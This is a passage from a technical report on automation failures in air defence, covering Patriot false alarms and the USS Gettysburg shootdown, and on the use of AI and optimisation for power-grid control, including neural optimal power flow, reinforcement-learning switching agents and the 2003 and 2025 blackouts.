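| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

In the last row, the software correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, yet four out of five of its alarms are false. For fewer than 1 per cent of alarms to be false, it could misidentify no more than about one friendly sortie in 450,000.

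The two shootdowns in 11 engagements amount to about 1 per 20,000 sorties. The software's own error rate was probably higher, because many of the 41,000 sorties never came near a Patriot and crews may have rejected other false alarms that were not counted.

An independent check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose IFF clears 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft that the classifier mistakes for threats. At 1 in 1,000, the 41 false alarms fall to about two, and the false share drops from 82 to 19 per cent. If IFF then stops working and nobody notices, the false share returns to 82 per cent, but the crew will still treat each alarm as probably real.

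The share of alarms that are false depends as much on the number of missiles as on the quality of the software. With 900 missiles instead of nine, and the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, only 4 per cent of alarms would be false. This supports Guetlein's idea of automating more as an attack grows, as long as the attack is real. The same arithmetic applies to a machine-learning classifier, since the formula uses nothing about the software except its error rates.

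### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to an Air Force Times report on the Navy's investigation, which was released in December 2025.

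Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier group that night, sooner than the Americans had expected. The two jets appeared on Gettysburg's system as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Several systems that could have corrected this belief were working badly. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had intermittent faults, such as showing out-of-date replies. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly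 before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

Gettysburg and the rest of the carrier group were poorly prepared to work together. The ship was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. It took no part in planning the day's air strikes on the Houthis, and its captain was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against the Houthi response.

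The mistake should have ended after the first missile launch. Within about a minute, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The second launch was about a minute after the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented it.

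A working IFF system would probably have prevented the shootdown. The crew might also have prevented it if they had known that IFF had failed, because they would have understood "unknown" to mean only that the ship lacked information. Investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025.

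According to TWZ, Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves this out. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, so anyone who read only the summary would think the failure was purely human.

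### Complexity, trust or software development?

Perrow's theory that small failures in complex, tightly coupled systems will inevitably combine fits Gettysburg best. The crew might have coped with a broken data link, a faulty IFF system or an early Houthi attack alone, but they faced all three together. Investigators still found the shootdown avoidable, because the equipment had been failing for weeks. That finding deserves some caution, since it is easier to pick out the warnings that mattered once the outcome is known.

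Perrow's theory fits Dhahran badly because the accident did not depend on an unforeseeable interaction. A single error grew at a constant rate, the Army had data on it, and a restart would have removed it. The 2003 accident happened under extreme time pressure, but it did not depend on an unforeseeable interaction either, since earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem.

Hawley blames the 2003 shootdowns on what he calls "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to crews, without checking whether people were able to do it. On Patriot, crews had to catch a rare mistake within seconds. The Army trained these crews in fixed routines and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The branch had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained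 to such a limited standard".

Unwarranted trust also played a part on the Gettysburg, where sailors assumed that IFF and the data link were working. It explains little about Dhahran, where the software raised no alarm for the crew to doubt. On the Vincennes, the ship had correct altitude data but the crew acted on a false report, so part of the problem was closer to too little trust in the machine. Telling crews to trust the machine less would therefore not have prevented all four failures. Crews needed to know which of its outputs were reliable at that moment, and Hawley's proposals for training them in judgement come closer to this than the phrase "unwarranted trust" suggests. He also warns against blaming operators too much, because he traces their mistakes to decisions that designers and commanders made years earlier.

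Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines those earlier decisions. Ding, a political scientist, argues that the American military usually develops software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design and testing, and that users have little say until the end. As a result, users get awkward displays, and developers do not learn how the system will be used in practice. When tests reveal a fault, it is often too late and too expensive to change the design.

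All four cases give this theory some support. An operator on the Vincennes had to move a range gate by hand. Patriot's developers did not know how long soldiers left the system running. Its misclassification problem persisted through several rounds of tests before 2003. The Navy paid to correct faults in Aegis after the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets.

But the theory may be too easy to confirm, because after almost any software accident one can find something users might have told developers sooner. A better test would compare systems built with and without close user involvement. Ding offers one favourable example, but that software, which the military developed in short cycles and used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, did not control weapons.

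Ding also overstates his case on Dhahran when he writes that the Army could not have prevented the failure by improving its culture and organisation. By GAO's dates, the developers released a correction five days after they received the Israeli data, which is fast. The Army's warning to its users was weaker. If the Army had told crews to restart the system every eight hours, the old software would have been good enough.

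Hawley's and Ding's explanations are also not fully independent, because Ding relies on Hawley's recollection that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because of the money already spent. The two mostly agree about the causes but differ in emphasis. The test that followed the 2003 shootdowns suggests that neither remedy is enough alone, since poorly trained crews using revised software made the same kind of mistake.

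In each of the four cases, a person or a computer had information that could have prevented the failure, but it did not reach the person who needed it in time. The correct altitude was in the Vincennes' data. Army officials knew about the drifting gate, testers knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and sailors on Gettysburg had seen IFF fail repeatedly. This pattern is more hopeful than Perrow's view, because organisations can improve how they pass on warnings. Machine learning could make that harder, because a learned classifier may have a weakness that nobody has found yet.

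The cases also show that requiring human approval is not enough. On both ships, the captain decided to fire based on a false picture of what was in the air. However, all four cases are failures that led to major inquiries, so they do not show how often crews were right to trust the same systems, as they were with nine missiles in 2003.

### The F-15s lost over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack.

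Some commentators took this to mean Patriot, which Kuwait also operates. On 5 March New Lines Magazine wrote that the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, and used the incident to warn about AI in weapons. It also mentioned a rival account. The Wall Street Journal had cited three people familiar with early reports who suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

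Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also reported, from its own sources, that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. If that is right, a pilot misidentified the jets and Patriot's software was not involved.

Neither government appears to have published a final finding. The investigation was still open in September, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The same article reports that specialists who studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 hit at least one of the jets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause. On 6 December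 the Associated Press still attributed them to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Until there is a finding, the incident should not count as a failure of automated missile defence.

Pilots misidentify aircraft too. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM, in a preliminary finding, called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". If Kuwaiti pilots did shoot down all three F-15Es, that incident is also evidence about human error rather than automated defences, and they destroyed more friendly aircraft in one morning than American Patriots did during the whole 2003 invasion. A fair judgement of automated defences would compare their error rate with that of people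 doing the same job.

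## How can AI redirect power flows, and how can it get them wrong?

AI could help grid operators compare thousands of possible changes to generator output and switch positions faster than conventional software. Most of the tools in control rooms only advise people. At least one that its users call AI searches through ordinary power-flow calculations instead of learning from data. Models that learn from data to do this job are mostly still in research, where they are very fast and usually almost right.

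### The optimal power flow problem

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that the grid can carry safely. In simplified form, the software has to

minimise Σ_g c_g × P_g

while meeting three kinds of condition:

- Power balance: at every node, generation − demand = the power flowing out along the lines
- Generator limits: P_g,min ≤ P_g ≤ P_g,max
- Line limits: |F_l| ≤ F_l,max

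P_g is the output of generator g in megawatts, c_g is its cost per megawatt-hour, and F_l is the flow on line l. The full version also limits the voltage at every node. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, explain that the full version's equations are non-linear and non-convex. A solver can therefore stop at a solution that is cheaper than any similar one, even though a cheaper one exists elsewhere.

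Engineers often use a linear approximation that assumes voltages stay near their normal values. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a software survey by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), the approximation is usually within 1 or 2 per cent of the full calculation but can be off by about 25 per cent. The full calculation takes 18 times as long on a network the size of Britain's.

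Speed matters because operators have to solve the problem many times. The N-1 rule adds a case for every major component that could fail, and uncertainty about wind and sunshine multiplies the cases. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reliability study can involve millions of scenarios. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that the calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies.

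### An example with two lines

Suppose a power station sends 300 MW to a city over two parallel lines. Reactance, the main part of a high-voltage line's impedance, is 1 for line A and 2 for line B. The flow divides in inverse proportion to reactance, so line A carries 300 × 2/3 = 200 MW and line B carries 100 MW. If each line has a limit of 180 MW, line A is overloaded even though the two limits add up to 360 MW.

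One solution is redispatch, which means changing the generators' outputs. Suppose power from the distant station costs €40 per megawatt-hour and power from a smaller station in the city costs €100. Line A carries two-thirds of the distant station's output, so that station can send at most 270 MW. The city station has to supply the other 30 MW, which adds 30 × €60 = €1,800 an hour to the cost.

The other solution is topology control. Suppose the distant station has two 150 MW generators feeding the same busbar, the metal bar in a substation where lines and generators meet. Opening a switch can divide the busbar so that each generator feeds one line. Each line then carries 150 MW, whatever its reactance.

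| Action | Line A | Line B | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 MW (overloaded) | 100 MW | €12,000 |
| Redispatch 30 MW | 180 MW | 90 MW | €13,800 |
| Divide the busbar | 150 MW | 150 MW | €12,000 |
| Switch off line A | 0 MW | 300 MW (overloaded) | €12,000 |

As in the three-line example, switching off the overloaded line makes matters worse.

The N-1 rule makes the choice harder. Without dividing the busbar, the distant station could send only 180 MW, because either line might have to carry all of it. That would add €7,200 an hour to the original cost. Dividing the busbar avoids this cost, but if a line then fails, the city loses the generator connected to that line. Someone therefore has to keep 150 MW of reserve ready, and software that checks only line loads would miss this need.

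### Neural networks that predict a dispatch

A neural network, a common kind of machine-learning model, can learn to imitate a solver. Engineers solve the exact problem for thousands of demand patterns and train the network to reproduce the answers. Giraud and colleagues did this for four test grids of 57 to 793 nodes, using 40,000 demand patterns for each.

In a comparison of two designs, one network predicted settings for the generators and left a conventional program to calculate the resulting flows, which was 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the whole problem. The other predicted the voltage at every node, from which the flows follow by simple arithmetic, and was about 6,800 to 60,000 times as fast. Both came within about 4 per cent of the lowest cost.

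Some errors were far larger than the average. On the 300-node grid, the first design broke line limits by an average of 0.002 in normalised units, but in the worst of 5,000 test cases it broke one by 1.2, or 600 times the average. Software can easily correct an out-of-range generator setting by moving it back to the limit, but it cannot do the same for the flow on a line, because physics determines that flow.

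Larger grids seem to be harder. Jin and colleagues trained one type of network on grids of increasing size and scored how badly its predictions broke the power balance and the line limits, adjusting for the number of nodes:

| Nodes in the grid | Violation score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06 |
| 57 | 0.17 |
| 118 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 15.6 |

They also trained networks on two small grids and tested them on a third that was not in the training data. With ordinary training, the violation score on the 118-node grid was 26.3 for one design and 12.3 for another. Penalising violations during training reduced the second score to 0.9, which still leaves some violations. Errors were larger at nodes with many connections, where a mistake can affect several lines. All of these grids used synthetic data, because researchers have little access to data from real ones.

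A low-cost dispatch can still be unusable. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), the best model's predictions came within 1 per cent of the optimal cost on every test grid but were often infeasible. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) concludes that strict feasibility still requires an optimisation step after the prediction.

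The most plausible use for these networks is therefore as a first pass, where a network could screen a million scenarios and send those it rates as dangerous to an exact solver. This keeps most of the speed, but the solver would never check a dangerous scenario that the network wrongly rated as safe.

### Learning to switch by trial and error

Topology control is harder to optimise than generator output because a switch is either open or closed, and the number of combinations grows extremely fast. One competition grid had 118 substations, and each line end, generator, load and storage unit could connect to either of two busbars. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) counts 532 such choices, which gives an upper limit of 2^532 configurations, or about 10^160. For this reason, *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable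 Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) calls real-time topology optimisation impractical for operators and proposes preparing a short list of useful configurations.

Reinforcement learning is a way to find good actions without checking them all. A program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to high rewards. The French grid operator RTE created a series of competitions for such agents, "Learning to Run a Power Network", which ran from 2019 to 2023. Competitors used Grid2Op, a simulator that advances in five-minute steps. At each step an agent can do nothing, switch a line on or off, or move equipment from one busbar to another. Some versions also allow redispatch. The run ends early if the grid collapses.

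Most of the successful agents act only when a line is close to its limit. Some of the best in the competitions also tried out sequences of actions in the simulator before choosing one. Their method was based on AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed for chess and Go.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared these methods on the competitions' smallest grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. It allows 405 actions, or 203 after removing duplicates. Each simulated scenario lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days:

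| Method | Average share of the scenario survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| Learned redispatch | 20.7% |
| Basic learned switching | 40.3% |
| Best learned switching without planning ahead | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero method, original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero method, pass-or-fail reward | 98.4% |

The last result is among the strongest of 2026, but an average of 98.4 per cent could mean that three in every 100 simulated months ended in a collapse halfway through, which no transmission operator would accept. However, the test grid is far more fragile than a real one and lasts only about three days without intervention. The score is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it is little help in estimating how often any of them would fail in a real control room.

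It is also unclear how much the learning contributes. Zetto and colleagues found that a version that searched without guidance from a learned model did nearly as well as the guided versions and needed less training. Programs that used no reinforcement learning had also reached the top three in several competitions. The study suggests that the agent's skill may come more from search and physics-based rules than from learning.

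### Searching for switches on real grids

The tools closest to daily use mostly rely on search. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has one called GridOptions. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe it in *GridOptions Tool*, a paper for CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers. The tool's first version covered nine substations in a crowded part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt network.

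Each evening, GridOptions calculates approximate flows for every permitted configuration in every forecast hour of the next day, including the flows after each possible failure. It keeps the configurations that stay safe for long periods, then looks for the sequence over the day that best balances low line loads against few switching operations. A conventional program checks the 20 to 30 most promising plans with the full power-flow equations, and an operator chooses one. The whole calculation may take an hour. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, calls GridOptions "AI-based", but no step involves training a model.

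German grid operators worked with researchers to test a more exact method. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) applied mathematical optimisation to data from 71 past days. In simulation, optimising topology and redispatch together required about 7 per cent less redispatch than optimising redispatch alone. A typical hour of data took 34 minutes of processor time. Because the model left out some operational constraints, the study recommends keeping a human in the loop.

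These missing constraints are a common obstacle. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed European operators proposed configurations and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The reasons for rejection included too many switching operations, unsafe voltages and effects on neighbouring grids. A research program that leaves out such constraints can find solutions that look excellent but that no operator would accept.

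### Language models in the control room

Language models do a different job, which is to help operators interpret alarms. A large disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms at once, and operators have to work out which ones matter. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, offers a test version of an assistant that answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a similar alarm dashboard that uses a model running on the organisation's own computers. Both are based on general-purpose models.

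Researchers are also connecting language models to grid software. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a model that works with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, to support control-room decisions. This division of labour makes sense because a power-flow program can calculate the effect of operating a switch, while the language model interprets the question and explains the result. However, the model could still query the program about the wrong line or leave the one important alarm out of its summary, and its answer might show no sign of the error.

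ERCOT warned in August 2025 that language models lacked safety guardrails, had little training data about power systems and were not adapted to physical principles. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so the concern about their knowledge is probably out of date. They still need guardrails, particularly if an assistant is allowed to send commands as well as answer questions.

### How an accurate model can overload a line

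The cheapest solution to an optimal power flow problem often lies exactly at a limit. In the two-line example, the best redispatch loads line A to its limit of 180 MW, so a model whose errors average zero would overload the line about half the time. If it set the distant station 6 MW too high, line A would carry 184 MW.

One overload of that size would probably do no harm, since lines can usually exceed their normal limits for a while. But the model may be making similar errors on many lines at once, which would use up the margin that operators need for the next failure. A simple remedy is to have the model target lower flows. A target of 174 MW on line A would cost another €540 an hour, so safety margins reduce the savings that justified using the model.

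Distribution shift can cause much larger errors. Suppose line A is out of service 1 per cent of the time and the model's training data included no such outages. The model still sets the distant station to produce 270 MW, although line B, now alone, can carry only 180 MW. Its error averages 0.9 MW over the year, or 0.3 per cent of the city's demand, but during the outage it loads line B to 150 per cent of its limit.

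Rare weather can have the same effect. Giraud and colleagues trained their neural networks on demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal level, so a heatwave that raised demand to 105 per cent would fall outside the training range. Storms can also disable several lines at once, leaving a grid layout that the training data did not include. NESO lists fragility to grid changes and poorer accuracy on unfamiliar data among the weaknesses of machine learning for this work. An exact solver does not have these weaknesses, provided its model of the grid is correct.

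False measurements can mislead any software. ERCOT found that most pricing errors in its real-time market came from wrong data entering the conventional program that dispatches generators, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Wrong data could also mislead a learned switching agent. If a faulty meter showed 150 MW on line A when the true flow was 200 MW, an agent that acts only near the limit would do nothing.

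Control rooms reduce this risk by checking measurements against one another, since the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it. The agents in Zetto and colleagues' experiments learned fastest when they received only the line loads, without voltages, generation or demand. That may be the best choice in a simulator where every reading is correct, but it could weaken the protection that cross-checking provides, because the agent has less information for spotting errors.

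A reward can also leave out a hazard. The pass-or-fail reward that performed best in the same study gives an agent 1 point for every step the grid survives and 0 if it collapses. The agent therefore scores the same whether lines run at 60 or 99 per cent of their limits, until something fails. The reward also does not directly penalise unnecessary switching, which wears out equipment. However, a more complicated reward that also counted costs and spare capacity cut average survival to about 56 per cent of the scenario.

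Giraud and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a second version of the network that predicts generator settings, adding a penalty for the worst possible violations of generator limits. In this design, the penalty could not cover the lines. The worst line violation in the tests rose from 1.2 to 1.8 on the 300-node grid but fell slightly on the 793-node grid. The penalty may therefore not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not protect the lines.

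Finally, an agent cannot learn about dangers that its simulator does not model. At each step, Grid2Op calculates the flows after the grid has settled. Real switching can cause voltage swings and oscillations within seconds, and generators may disconnect before the grid settles. An agent could earn a perfect score in the simulator with an action that would fail this way on a real grid.

Operators' tools have the same gap. NESO found that none could yet handle line loads, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale. Most use the linear approximation, which is least reliable when the grid is under stress. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes a search whose first stage is designed to treat limits on flow and voltage as preferences. This is reasonable if a later stage and a person enforce the limits, but it would be dangerous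 to connect the first stage directly to the switches.

### What operators have deployed, and with what authority

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in power grids. ERCOT has models that forecast, from two hours to a week ahead, how much energy the batteries on its grid will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. One tool averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model, and a separate deep-learning model helps in some extreme weather. The models do not control any equipment, but staff use the forecasts to understand the market and the grid, so a bad forecast can lead them to a bad decision.

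When ERCOT published its review in August 2025, it was also developing a tool to find pricing errors, but it listed faster optimal power flow only as a possibility. The obstacles included incomplete data and NERC's security standards, which limit the use of cloud computing.

Other American projects are further from grid control. PJM announced in 2025 that it would use AI from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, to help process applications to connect new power stations. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, created by presidential order in November 2025, is a programme to use AI for scientific research. In Britain, NESO is working with Tapestry on software to improve the instructions NESO sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO expects the software to lower costs and improve reliability but has not yet reported measured results.

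Transmission operators also use software for advice on switching. NESO's survey counted 13 with topology tools at least partly in operation. INL's *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a guide from a US national laboratory, rates the technology's readiness 9 out of 9, while NESO considers it immature. Distinguishing between methods makes these assessments easier to reconcile. Conventional optimisation already works in practice, but NESO found only a handful of operators in the early stages of adding machine learning. LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy foundation, lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion but doesn't describe how much authority the software has.

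Switzerland's grid operator has gone further, but in buying balancing energy rather than in operating switches. Balancing energy is the extra generation or reduced output that corrects a mismatch between supply and demand. According to Steiner's article *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, on the company's website, a program called Optimizer Autopilot forecasts the need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without prior approval. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results, so this is closed-loop control with a human on the loop. The company calls the program AI but does not say whether the part that makes the purchases is a learned model.

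The program began as an adviser, but operators were sceptical and rarely used it, partly because it took too much time. Managers brought in interns to help maximise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the program into an autopilot. Usage is a poor measure of whether to give a tool more authority, because people can use a bad tool often. The company may well have tested the program's decisions too, but it has not published figures.

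Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the program first uses reserves that operators would otherwise call up manually, saving the fast automatic reserves for critical situations. This limits the danger because, if the program buys too little energy, the automatic reserves can usually cover the difference, and the first consequence is a higher bill.

| Tool | What it does | Who acts | Kind of software |
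|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and demand forecasts | Predicts conditions up to a week ahead | Staff | Machine learning |
| TenneT's GridOptions (first version) | Recommends substation configurations | Operator chooses | Search and optimisation |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot | Buys balancing energy | Software, while operators watch | "AI" of an unstated type |

No transmission operator has publicly reported letting a learned model open or close switches without approval. NESO found that topology tools were not integrated with the systems that monitor and control the grid, so a person generally has to transfer the advice to those systems. Koster likewise describes the first tools in control rooms as giving one-way recommendations from software to operator. NESO's survey credits the best product with "automated execution for 95%" of topology actions, but this probably refers to running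 the calculations, since the tools are not connected to the control system.

### The benefits operators report

The clearest saving comes from North America, where a commercial tool that advises on topology saved $100 million in congestion costs, according to NESO. NESO estimates that considering two or three switching actions at a time, instead of the usual one, could save a further 1 to 3 per cent of Britain's balancing costs, which were £2.5 billion in 2023/24. A 3 per cent saving would be about £75 million a year. University studies have suggested savings of up to 50 per cent, but achieving these would require long calculations and more simultaneous switching than a control room could manage. NESO's estimate is more believable, although it appears in a report that recommends investing in the technology.

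TenneT's tool showed that even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts Germany's congestion costs at about €2.8 billion for 2024. A 7 per cent reduction there would save almost €200 million a year if costs fell in line with volume. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the German study compared its method with no topology optimisation, and operators already do some by hand.

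Faster software would also let operators compare more topologies before the forecast changes. German operators take about 45 minutes to choose a topology manually, and Belgian operators try to finish in under 30, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. The reported gains from the Dutch and German tools come from search or mathematical optimisation. A learned model might achieve similar gains in seconds, but operators would still need time to check the resulting flows.

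## What do large blackouts show about automatic control?

Fixed-rule automation contributed to both the North American blackout of August 2003 and the Iberian blackout of April 2025. In 2003, alarm software failed without anyone noticing, and operators misjudged the state of their grid for about an hour and a half. In 2025, generators disconnected one after another so quickly that operators could do nothing useful in the last half-minute. Learned control caused neither blackout, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

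### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight American states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the day was hot but not unusually so, and at 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

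The regional coordinator, MISO, was already having trouble monitoring the grid. It used a state estimator, a program that fits the available measurements into one consistent model. At 12:15 the results stopped matching the measurements because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the program's automatic five-minute cycle, corrected the model and went to lunch without turning the cycle back on. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the program failed again because the model did not receive the status of another line, which had disconnected at 14:02. The program was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

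FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped at 14:14. The main server running it failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. FirstEnergy then lost four major lines:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | above 120% |

The first three lines touched trees that had grown too tall. After losing the Harding-Chamberlin line, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and operators had 30 minutes to make it safe again. The Hanna-Juniper line failed after 26 minutes. The operators did not know that either line was out.

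People elsewhere noticed signs of trouble. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm, so they saw no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 about voltage swings, and finally warned that the plant was close to shutting down. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the company's computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

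By then power from the lost lines was overloading smaller ones, which sagged and failed in turn. A relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line although there was no short circuit. Relays of this type divide voltage by current and disconnect the line if the result is low, which usually indicates a fault. The voltage was about 91 per cent of normal and the current about 120 per cent of the line's rating, so the result was about 76 per cent of its value at normal voltage and full load (0.91 ÷ 1.2). That was low enough to trigger the relay. Other relays across Ohio and Michigan then disconnected overloaded lines as if they had faults. By 16:13, seven minutes later, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

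The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the cascade. That was about 22 per cent of the area's demand, but only 2.4 per cent of what the blackout eventually cut off. Even with working alarms, operators may not have been able to do it in time, because FirstEnergy could switch off few customer circuits remotely and would have had to start early.

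### Why nobody noticed that the alarms had stopped

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains the software fault using interviews with GE Energy, which made the software, and others. A coding error let two processes write to the same data at once if their timing coincided within milliseconds, a type of fault called a race condition. When that happened on 14 August, it corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. New events piled up until the server failed. The backup server then took over the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later.

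Engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault, and could reproduce it only by slowing the system down. GE Energy said that the software had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. That total is less reassuring than it sounds because more than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 control rooms would accumulate three million hours in about three and a half years.

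An empty alarm screen looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has stopped, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The failing servers paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the computer staff restarted the main server, saw that all its processes were running and believed they had fixed it. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not check with the control room whether alarms were working.

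The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, so the operators' screens still looked plausible, although they sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Some staff had seen the alarms fail before, but when other companies called about problems, the operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

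GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that blamed its software for the blackout, and said that operators still had access to accurate information. They did, but they would have had to search through many screens by hand to find it, and they did not know they needed to. FirstEnergy could have made up for the fault with better procedures. If its staff had sent a test alarm at the end of the 15:08 restart, they would have discovered the problem almost an hour before the cascade.

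### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout covered mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on their findings, describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

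Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long high-voltage lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so a grid needs generators or large coils called shunt reactors to absorb the surplus.

Voltage in Spain began to vary significantly at 10:30. Power on the grid also oscillated in the half-hour before the blackout. Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations with measures agreed in advance. The measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations made the voltage low. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had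 to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

The final half-minute went as follows, with the last time from Digital Substation and the others from the ENTSO-E briefing:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
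| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

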